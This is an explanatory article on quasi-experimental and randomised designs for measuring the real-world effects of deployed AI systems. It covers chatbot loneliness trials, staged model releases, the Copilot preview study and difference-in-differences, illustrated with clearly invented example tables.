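# Quasi-experimental designs for measuring the effects of deployed AI systems

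## Why the effect of a deployed AI system is hard to see

A quasi-experiment is a study that estimates a causal effect from differences in exposure that the researcher did not randomise. Economists and epidemiologists have long used such studies to evaluate laws, taxes and health programmes, which governments seldom assign at random. The same methods work for AI systems that the public already uses. When a developer launches a product in one country months before another, a regulator blocks it, or a data centre fails for an afternoon, some people have the system and others don't, and a researcher can compare them. The comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes, and researchers using these designs spend most of their effort establishing those reasons.

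Suppose a company wants to know whether access to its chatbot makes users lonelier. Even with millions of users and a log of every conversation, it cannot look up the answer, because nobody recorded how lonely the same users would have been without the chatbot.

A benchmark score describes a model's answers to a fixed set of test questions, so it doesn't measure the model's effect on the people who use it. Even when a benchmark covers the skill users need, the score can be a poor guide to how they fare. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to work out what was wrong in short medical scenarios and what to do about it. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group, most of whom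 searched the web or relied on what they knew, did better than the people using the models. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how their users fared. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap, but finding out would require another study with human participants.

Counts of reported incidents don't show how many people a system harmed. Suppose 300 users of a chatbot write to its developer in one year to say that they have lost touch with their friends. Among ten million users, many thousands would lose touch with friends in any year even without the chatbot. The 300 could include people the chatbot isolated, people it helped and people it didn't affect. Most lonely users also never write to anyone about it.

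### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe the problem using two potential outcomes for each person. The treatment is the thing whose effect a study measures, here access to a chatbot. Y(1) is the loneliness a person would report with the treatment, Y(0) is the loneliness the same person would report at the same moment without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each person. For people who have the chatbot, the missing Y(0) is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the treatment. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group of people without the treatment.

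The invented figures below show what goes wrong when the comparison group is a bad match. Loneliness is scored from 0 to 100, and the table includes both potential outcomes, which no real study could observe.

| Person | Has the chatbot | Lives alone | Y(0) | Y(1) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| B | yes | yes | 54 | 52 | 52 |
| C | yes | no | 48 | 46 | 46 |
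| D | no | yes | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| E | no | no | 34 | 32 | 34 |
| F | no | no | 28 | 26 | 28 |

The chatbot lowers everyone's loneliness by two points. Yet the users average 52 and the non-users 34, so a survey would find the users 18 points lonelier. The Y(0) column explains it: without the chatbot the users would have averaged 54, which is already 20 points above the non-users before the chatbot has had any effect on anyone. Write D = 1 for people with the chatbot, D = 0 for people without it, and E[ ... | D = 1] for an average among the people with it. Then

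E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

or, with the numbers from the table, 18 = −2 + 20. The survey gap on the left equals the true effect on the users plus a gap that would have been there anyway.

Living alone is a confounder in this table, meaning that it affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome, and so distorts a simple comparison. A researcher who has recorded it can compare users with non-users separately among people who live alone and people who don't, which helps a little. Users are 15 points lonelier than non-users in both groups. That gap still reflects whatever else made A, B and C both lonely and keen on chatbots, and no adjustment can reliably remove the influence of something nobody measured.

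Real surveys probably have the same problem. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution about their exploratory analysis. Knowing which change came first is useful, but a divorce can cause both loneliness and chatbot use, and either can appear first.

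Studies can't measure individual effects, so they estimate averages, and the choice of average matters. The average effect on the treated is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among people who received the treatment, which is −2 in the table. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of giving people access, whether or not they use the system. Suppose a company gives 1,000 people a chatbot and 400 of them use it. Use makes those 400 lonelier by five points, and access does nothing to the other 600. The intention-to-treat effect is 400 × 5 / 1,000 = 2 points, while the average effect of use on the people who used it is 5 points. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product needs something like the intention-to-treat effect, while someone advising a person who already talks to the chatbot every night needs something closer to the effect on users.

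Writing the outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0), with only the person's own treatment in the brackets, also introduces an easily missed assumption of no interference, which means that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption would fail if someone started asking the chatbot instead of phoning a friend, and the friend therefore got fewer calls.

### Before and after

Comparing users with their own past, rather than with non-users, removes every difference between people that stays fixed over time, but it still mixes the system's effect with whatever else was changing over the same period.

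Suppose a university gives its first-year students a chatbot at the end of November. Their average loneliness score was 54 in September, 50 in October and 46 in November, falling as they made friends, and in December it is 44. If the earlier trend of four points a month had continued, the score would have reached 42 without the chatbot. On that assumption, which is the one behind the interrupted time series, the chatbot raised loneliness by two points. A simple comparison of November with December would suggest that it lowered loneliness by two points.

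A similar problem affected one of the larger trials of chatbots and loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomised whether they used text or one of two voices and what they talked about. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the team pointed out that every participant had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could account for the fall. The randomisation supports a comparison of voice with text, but not of using a chatbot with not using one. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day also ended up lonelier, but they chose how much extra time to spend, so confounders could explain the association.

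### What a randomised trial adds

A lottery deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will have similar shares of lonely people, sociable people, and people with unrecorded life changes such as a divorce or a new job. The bracketed term in the equation above, which is the gap that would have existed without the chatbot, is then zero on average. Both groups also go through the same December, so the time of year doesn't explain a difference between them.

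Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups in any one trial, so researchers report a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Such a trial now exists for the question about loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 American ChatGPT users, with 306 randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control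 group's single day of abstaining was meant to keep dropout similar between the groups and to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the abstaining ended, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02). The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and reported more social support, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for. Emotional state, broader well-being and hours worked did not change significantly.

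The answer to the opening question is a tentative yes, at least for established users who mostly want help with tasks, but the effect is small. In the sample that Fang and colleagues studied, a standard deviation of loneliness was 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be about 0.08 points. The estimate is also imprecise. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel causal claims, and the p-value here is well above that.

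Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. In the fourteen-day group 85.9% completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71. If the control participants who left were the ones whose loneliness was falling fastest, the trial overstates the effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, which is some reassurance. Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the control group abstained as instructed. An intention-to-treat comparison keeps the others in their assigned groups. Dropping them would make the groups less comparable, since people who cannot last two weeks without ChatGPT are unlikely to resemble people who can. But because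 it includes people who did not fully abstain, the estimate probably understates what two full weeks without AI would do.

### Why such trials are often missing

Money is one obstacle, though participants' fees in the deactivation experiment came to at most about $40,000, partly covered by an OpenAI grant. Sample size is a bigger one. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one of about 0.1. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.1 with the same statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) would take about nine times as many people, or some 5,600. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number somewhat. Most trials are far smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists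 who run studies of how AI access changes human performance. The median study the specialists discussed had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Trials are also slow. The deactivation experiment ran from May to July 2026 and the paper appeared in November, which is quick by academic standards but still long enough for developers to replace the models involved. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but one specialist told Paskov and colleagues that rerunning a trial requires recruiting a new set of people.

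The effect of a system is also hard to measure once everyone uses it, because some people will refuse to work without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 57 experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. A growing share of the developers it approached declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Among developers returning from an earlier round, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. METR considers the figure unreliable and probably too low, because the study missed the developers and tasks that would gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably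 discouraged some developers too.

When non-users are scarce, researchers can pay people to stop using AI, and Zhao and colleagues expect researchers to need this approach more as non-users become scarcer. But their experiment has a milder form of METR's problem. It included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so its results don't cover anyone who would have wanted more.

Education shows most clearly how thin the resulting evidence can be. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, describes a Stanford review of research on AI in schools and universities. The reviewers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, keep a repository that held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. They judged that 52 of them, about 3%, offered strong causal evidence. That percentage is a little unfair to the field, because the repository also includes descriptive studies and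 literature reviews that did not set out to measure an effect. But most of the studies that did also fell short. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, and only 32 met the reviewers' standard. A language model did the first screening and may have wrongly excluded a few good papers. The great majority of the papers that passed were randomised trials, so strong quasi-experiments are even rarer.

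### What "quasi-experimental" means

One study in the Stanford review shows how a comparison can arise without randomisation. As Walker and colleagues describe it, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at an online mathematics platform where some problems were text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and others were graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

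Researchers disagree about how much credibility the label "quasi-experimental" should give such a study. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (De Vocht et al., 2021) noted that the literature was ambiguous about the definition. Many researchers use "quasi-experiment" and "natural experiment" interchangeably. The University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025) announced a British framework for health research that defines a natural experiment broadly, as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups.

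In *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, Renson and Westreich (2025) identify two definitions in use and argue that only the stricter one justifies extra trust. Under the stricter definition, a study is quasi-experimental if uncontroversial assumptions are enough to establish the causal effect. A study of lottery winners qualifies, since nobody doubts that winning is unrelated to the health a player would otherwise have had. The looser definition requires only that the method can account for unmeasured confounders under some assumptions, which may be doubtful.

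Their test case is difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. It relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Whether two changes are the same depends on the scale. If a risk rises from 5% to 10% in one group and from 35% to 40% in the other, both rise by five percentage points, but the first doubles and the second grows by a seventh. Assuming equal changes in points will usually give a different effect from assuming equal changes in proportion, even with the same data, and there is seldom a logical reason to prefer either. Such an assumption is hard to call uncontroversial, and they describe using the label anyway as "stolen methodological valor".

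Renson and Westreich say researchers mostly use difference-in-differences when the groups were different to begin with. They argue against saving the method for treatments that arrived more or less by accident, because in those cases comparing outcomes afterwards would be enough. In John Snow's study of water supply and cholera, for example, they note that death rates before the change were 14 per 1,000 in one group and 8 per 1,000 in the other.

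They seem right about credibility but less persuasive about vocabulary. Difference-in-differences is commonly called quasi-experimental, and this broad use of the word does little harm as long as nobody takes it as a measure of credibility. The credibility of a study of a chatbot ban depends on the strength of the case for its assumptions in that country and month, whatever the design is called.

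Most of these studies use one of four designs. A staged release gives a system to some users, regions or organisations before others, so that those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Difference-in-differences compares the change in outcomes among people who received the system with the change over the same period among people who did not. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as the risk score at which a hospital's software raises an alarm. The instrumental variables method relies on something that changes how much people use a system and affects their outcomes only through that use. An outage at the provider might meet both conditions.

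## Staged release as a source of comparison groups

Suppose a university releases a chatbot in stages, to students in its northern halls of residence in February and to students in its southern halls in April. Each group that gets access at the same time is a wave. In March the northern students average 49 on the loneliness scale and the southern students 46. If the two waves would otherwise have had the same average, the southern students show what the northern students would have scored without the chatbot, and access has raised loneliness by three points. For any month in which only wave 1 has access,

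effect of access = E[Y | wave 1] − E[Y | wave 2]

This is an intention-to-treat effect, because it includes northern students who never open the chatbot. The time of year can't explain the gap, since both waves are compared in the same March.

The comparison ends in April, so it can't detect loneliness that takes a year to develop. It also weakens if southern students borrow a friend's login or use a rival chatbot while they wait. Someone also has to measure loneliness among people who don't have the product yet, because the developer's logs don't cover them.

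### Three reasons to stage a release

Most staged releases of AI systems had aims other than measuring effects. One is to limit damage by keeping the number of users small until the developer has found the worst faults. Another is to give defenders time, for instance by letting the people who maintain important software use a model before attackers can. Of these aims, only measurement requires a later wave of users who resemble the first.

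A developer that stages a release to limit damage should start with careful users it can monitor closely, while one that does so to help defenders should start with the organisations that have the most to protect. Either choice makes the first wave of users different from later ones.

OpenAI had all three aims in mind, at least loosely, when it staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation and spam. It wanted time to analyse risks and benefits between releases, and hoped that researchers and the public would use the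 delay to adapt.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, not by who could use it. Anyone could download each version on the day it came out, so no group was left waiting that could serve as a comparison. Four research organisations worked with OpenAI during the staged release, on questions such as whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation and whether software can detect it, but they didn't compare people who had GPT-2 with people who didn't. OpenAI also watched public forums and found little sign of misuse, though it conceded that it would struggle to see what governments and other skilled groups were doing. Outsiders built their own copies of GPT-2, and one group published a similar model, so even if OpenAI had made some people wait, they might have had access to a comparable model anyway.

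### Who went first in 2026

By 2026 developers were staging access by customer. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The stated purpose was defence, and Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available.

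A second wave followed in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would now join. The number of flaws those 150 found with their ordinary tools in April and May is a poor baseline for the first wave, because Anthropic picked many of them for being in industries that the first wave had mostly left out, such as power, water and healthcare. A water company and a browser maker have different code and different security teams, and would have found different numbers of flaws even without the model. The first partners also fix software that others use, so a repair to Linux in April protects organisations that don't get the model until June.

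OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an even smaller first wave. On 26 June the company limited the model to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers...*). OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and expected broader availability within weeks. It also gave its own reason for a phased release: the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. It had not named any of the customers, so outside researchers could not tell who was in the first wave. Organisations that the government trusts with a sensitive model probably have better security than most, which would affect almost any outcome measured in a study of cyberattacks.

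In September the gap between waves shrank to days. OpenAI judged that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that it delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards. The model then went first to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A gap of a few days might be long enough to notice a crash or a flood of spam, but it is far too short to learn whether a model changes how people work or whom they talk to.

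The flagship models released in November left even fewer groups to compare. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released both models to developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers on the same day, 17 November. People on other plans are a possible comparison group, but a poor one, because people who pay for a chatbot tend to use it more and for different things.

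Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public but restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. This isn't a staged release, because the general public isn't due to get Mythos later. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained at the June launch of the earlier pair that they were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. If that is also true of the current pair, researchers comparing their users could learn something about the effect of the safeguards but very little about the effect of access to the model, and the vetting would bias even what they learned about the safeguards.

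There is a reasonable case for releasing a model to everyone at once. If a developer has tested the model thoroughly, left a margin for capabilities the tests missed, made it hard to trick and monitored it for misuse, releasing it to a small group first adds little protection and makes other users wait. The case is stronger for a modest upgrade such as GPT-6.2 than for a model that crosses a new capability threshold, and it depends on the other safeguards working. In early June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities and knew of no other developer that did, though it launched Fable 5 publicly later that month.

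This argument is about limiting damage. Safeguards block forbidden uses, but a student who grows lonelier by chatting every evening is using the product as intended, so no filter would catch the harm. Releasing the product to everyone on the same day also removes the easiest way to measure that harm.

### Choosing the order of the waves

A developer that wants to measure effects should, if it can, draw lots for the order in which groups get access. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, because the groups with access form a staircase in a table. In this example, the university has four halls and draws lots to decide when each one gets the chatbot. The figures are invented average loneliness scores, and an asterisk marks the months with access.

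| Hall | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 51* | 49* | 47* | 45* |
| B | 50 | 48 | 49* | 47* | 45* |
| C | 50 | 48 | 46 | 47* | 45* |
| D | 50 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 45* |

Without the chatbot, loneliness scores in every hall would have fallen by two points a month as students made friends. The chatbot raises them by three points. Averaging across months hides this increase because the entries with access come mostly from later months, when everybody was less lonely. The ten entries with an asterisk average 47 and the ten without average 48, which wrongly suggests that the chatbot slightly reduces loneliness. Comparing halls within the same month recovers the three-point increase. Halls with access score 51 against 48 for those without in February, 49 against 46 in March and 47 against 44 in April. No hall has access in January, but the researcher can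 use that month to check that the halls started out alike. May allows no comparison because every hall has access by then.

Real halls would differ from one another, and four halls can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a lottery could easily put the loneliest hall first. Using forty halls would make this risk much smaller, even with the same total number of students. Strictly speaking, a stepped wedge with a lottery is a randomised trial, not a quasi-experiment. It suits a developer that has already decided to launch, because every hall eventually gets the product and the lottery determines only when each one gets it.

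Staggering a release by whether account numbers end in an odd or an even digit can be nearly as good as a lottery, because the last digit has nothing to do with how lonely the account's owner is. Releasing to the lowest numbers first is much worse, because companies usually number accounts in the order people signed up, so the first wave would consist of the keenest early adopters.

One advantage of releasing by region is that people in different countries are less likely to share logins or talk to each other about the product. But a launch in Canada three months before Australia gives the researcher only two places to compare, even if each has millions of users. An election or a heatwave in one of them would look like an effect of the product. Canadians and Australians may also have differed from the start, so researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each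 country changed.

Ordering by readiness is even worse. A hospital group might start with the wards that have new computers and enthusiastic managers, and those wards were probably improving already. Project Glasswing partly has this problem, because each of the 150 organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start, and the ones that qualified quickly probably already had the best security. If the developer turns readiness into a score with a fixed cutoff, a researcher may still be able to make a valid comparison by looking only at organisations close to the cutoff, as in regression discontinuity.

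Release by invitation is the worst of these orders for measuring effects, because the developer picks participants one by one, often for reasons tied to the outcome. Glasswing partners, for example, had code that attackers could use to cause a catastrophe. If the invitations went to the most important organisations, no uninvited group will match them, and statistical adjustment cannot fix that.

Anthropic could still have drawn lots among the 150 invited organisations and let half of them start a month later. That would have given it a fair comparison, but it would have left some of them exposed for another month. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it had good reason to let them all start as soon as they could.

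### What the Copilot preview can and cannot show

Researchers can sometimes find a usable comparison within an invitation-only release. On 29 June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, began a technical preview of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. For *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) interviewed Microsoft employees, who indicated that access went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and to volunteers who maintained popular projects. Comparing those people with other programmers would not have given a usable estimate of Copilot's effect, and the researchers also couldn't see who was using it.

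Xu and colleagues compared software projects by programming language. GitHub endorsed the preview for Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript and Go, but not for other common languages such as C, Java and PHP. The study covered only projects owned by Microsoft, where contributors were most likely to have access. It compared changes in activity between July 2020 and July 2022 in 1,660 projects written mainly in an endorsed language and 1,095 others. GitHub had the necessary data for both groups, so the researchers could also measure people who didn't have the product.

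After the preview began, the projects in endorsed languages had 17.7% more code added and 4.3% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) than the comparison would predict. Contributors also revised submitted pull requests 2.4% more, holding the number of pull requests constant. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra revision as a sign of lower quality at first submission.

These figures measure the effect of working in an endorsed language at a company where some people had Copilot. The effect on someone who used it could be much larger, but calculating it requires knowing how many people did. A preview member could also have tried Copilot in C or Java, which would shrink the measured gap.

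The larger worry is that something else may have affected Python and JavaScript projects around the same time. If Microsoft moved its busiest teams to Python projects in the summer of 2021, for instance, the extra code would look like an effect of Copilot. Xu and colleagues partly address this for revisions, finding no significant difference in trend between the two groups before the preview. The projects in endorsed languages had been less active at the start, but when the researchers matched projects on earlier activity, they still found a 1.9% increase in revisions. Matching on earlier activity can't rule out a new event that affected only some languages.

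The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits, or saved changes, they had made before the preview. Afterwards, commits fell by 19% in the busiest quarter and rose by 43.5% in the least busy quarter. But people who rank highest in one year have often been unusually busy that year, so on average they do less the next, with or without Copilot. People at the bottom tend to rise for the same reason. The published equations have no term for how equally busy contributors in the other languages changed, so unless the researchers split the comparison group in the same way, the sorting alone could explain some of the drop and the rise. The busiest quarter also reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, which is harder to attribute to sorting because people returning to a normal workload should review less too.

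The study lost its comparison group in June 2022, when GitHub began selling Copilot to the public and endorsing more languages, such as C and Java. By then it had about a year of data, far more than any outsider could collect between the release waves of GPT-6 Astra. Copilot in 2021 was much weaker than today's coding agents, so the study's results may not apply to them.

### How many people should go first

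The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat the size of the first wave as a trade-off between learning and harm. In their model a developer can release a system to μ people in a first period and decide in a second period whether to release it to all N people or withdraw it. The first release produces information about the system's harms with probability

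π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α if μ < κ, and 1 otherwise

Here κ is the smallest number of users certain to produce information, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the chance of producing information rises with size in smaller groups. Suppose N is ten million, κ is five million and α is 0.5. A first wave of 50,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and a wave of 200,000 has a 20% chance. Four times as many users only double the chance, so the earliest users add the most to it.

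Suppose also that a regulator expects the system to do $10 more harm than good per user in each period, counting harm to other people. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that information would show the system to be worth $20 per user after all, and a four-in-five chance that it would show a net loss of $17.50. With information, the regulator can release the system in the good case and withdraw it in the bad one, which is worth 1/5 × $20 = $4 for each of the ten million potential users. Without information it would keep the system off the market. If both periods count equally, the regulator should choose μ to maximise

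$4 × 10,000,000 × (μ/5,000,000)^0.5 − $10 × μ

The best choice is 800,000 users. The test has a 40% chance of producing information, so it brings an expected benefit of $16 million for an expected cost of $8 million. The general solution is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ, where Λ is the value of information per potential user divided by the expected loss per test user, or 4/10 in this example. With unequal periods, Λ also includes the weight on the future relative to the present.

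A developer that bears none of the harm to others would release the system to all ten million people at once if they were willing to pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that taxes, the usual remedy, fail when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. A tax on actual harm won't deter a developer that expects little harm. The regulator would have to adjust a tax on expected harm for the developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe and the developer has reason to misreport.

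They propose a two-stage policy that doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or require a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system more widely or must withdraw it.

The case for testing a system through staged release depends on being able to withdraw it. If release is irreversible, there is no later decision for the results to improve, so a regulator that expects harm should not run the test. This would apply to a model like GPT-2, which anyone could download and keep.

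Two models give different advice about how fast to adopt AI. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, Gans (2024) shows that when society learns about AI's harms by using it, faster adoption can be justified as long as it is reversible, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that knowledge about the risk of disaster arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the system, which gives society a reason to wait. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Researchers can study a model's hacking ability in a laboratory while the public waits, but they are unlikely to find out whether a chatbot isolates people over a year until people have used it for that long.

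In the Guerreiro model, the chance of learning depends on how many people are in the first wave, but not on who they are or whether comparable people are still waiting, both of which matter a great deal for measurement. If the first 800,000 users are volunteers who were already 20 points lonelier than everyone else, as in the earlier invented table of chatbot users, a simple comparison with non-users will be off by 20 points. Adding another million such volunteers would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of this kind of limited release. Anthropic promised to report what it learned, but Glasswing's choice of partners makes it weak evidence of what would happen after a general release.

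In the model, harm to others is also proportional to the number of users, so a small test is a scaled-down version of the full release. Some harms don't scale that way. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide safety evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on society. They point out that the wider effects of misinformation depend on things like social norms about sharing information and whether fact-checking institutions exist. A first wave of 800,000 people could show whether users believe false answers. It probably couldn't show what happens to newspapers or elections once everyone has the system, because 8% of a population may be too few to change how the rest behave.

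### Staging without a comparison group

A regulator can also loosen supervision of a system in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the AI's decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and for later patients they check a weekly sample.

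Relaxing supervision in stages is a sensible way to limit damage, because the strictest checks come when least is known about the system. But every patient in the pilot gets the AI, so the stages create no group of similar patients who see a doctor instead. Without that group, the physicians' reviews can show how often they disagree with the AI's prescriptions, but not whether patients' skin clears up faster or slower than it would have under a doctor. The state could create a comparison group by drawing lots among applicants and asking some to see a doctor in the usual way for the first few months.

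Patients who arrive just before and just after the switch at the 100th patient should be similar, apart from whether a physician approved the prescription in advance. Comparing them would give only a very rough estimate of the effect of advance approval, because there would be only a few dozen patients on each side.

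## Comparing changes between groups with difference-in-differences

The places and people that get an AI system first usually differed from the rest before it arrived. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing how much each group changed. Suppose a messaging app adds an AI assistant in one region and holds it back in another. These are invented numbers of harm reports per 10,000 sessions:

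| Region | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Without access | 18 | 21 | 3 |

After the launch, the region with access has five more reports than the other region, but it had two more to begin with. Its own reports rose by six, but reports also rose by three where nobody had the assistant. Subtracting three from six leaves an estimated effect of three extra reports per 10,000 sessions. Writing A for the average in the group with access and C for the average in the comparison group,

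effect = (A_after − A_before) − (C_after − C_before)

We use the comparison region to estimate what would have happened without access. Reports there rose by three, and the same rise in the region with access would have taken reports from 20 to 23. The actual figure was 26, which is three higher.

Researchers usually get the same number from a regression:

Y_gt = α_g + λ_t + β × D_gt + ε_gt

Y_gt is the outcome in group g and period t. The group effect α_g is each region's starting level, 20 or 18. The period effect λ_t is the change shared by both regions, 0 before the launch and 3 after it. D_gt equals 1 for the region with access after the launch and 0 otherwise, and ε_gt is noise. For that region after the launch, 26 = 20 + 3 + β, so β is 3. With more regions and months, the regression does the subtractions at once and also gives a standard error. Because D_gt records access rather than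 use, β is an intention-to-treat effect.

### Parallel trends

The estimate is right only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state this parallel trends assumption in terms of Y(0), the outcome without the treatment:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | access] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | no access]

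Nobody can observe the left-hand side, because by then the region has the assistant.

The two regions can have different levels of harm. If one has younger users who always file more reports, the subtraction removes that difference. But the assumption fails if the developer launched first where reports were already rising faster. If reports in the region with access would have risen by five anyway, the true effect is one, and the other two reports in the estimate are bias.

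The choice of scale matters too, as Renson and Westreich warned. Reports in the comparison region rose by a sixth. If reports in the other region would also have risen by a sixth, they would have reached 23.3, and the estimated effect is 2.7 instead of 3. The two estimates are close only because the regions started at similar levels.

Roth and colleagues also assume no anticipation, meaning that the treatment has no effect before it starts. An unannounced beta test could violate this assumption. If some users in the first region already had the assistant when the developer counted 20 reports, the baseline would include some of the harm and the estimate would be too low.

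### What earlier data can show

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing that the groups moved together before the launch. The standard way to do this is an event-study plot. For each period, it shows the gap between the groups minus the gap in the last period before launch. Points before the launch should lie near zero, and points after it trace the effect over time. Adding two earlier quarters to the invented example gives these values:

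| Quarter | With access | Without access | Gap | Value on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three before launch | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Two before launch | 19 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Last before launch | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| First after launch | 26 | 21 | 5 | 3 |

A steady gap before the launch suggests that the same forces were driving reports in both regions, but it can't show that they continued to do so afterward. If the first region made harm reports easier to file in the month of the launch, the gap would still be steady in the earlier quarters, but the estimate would be wrong.

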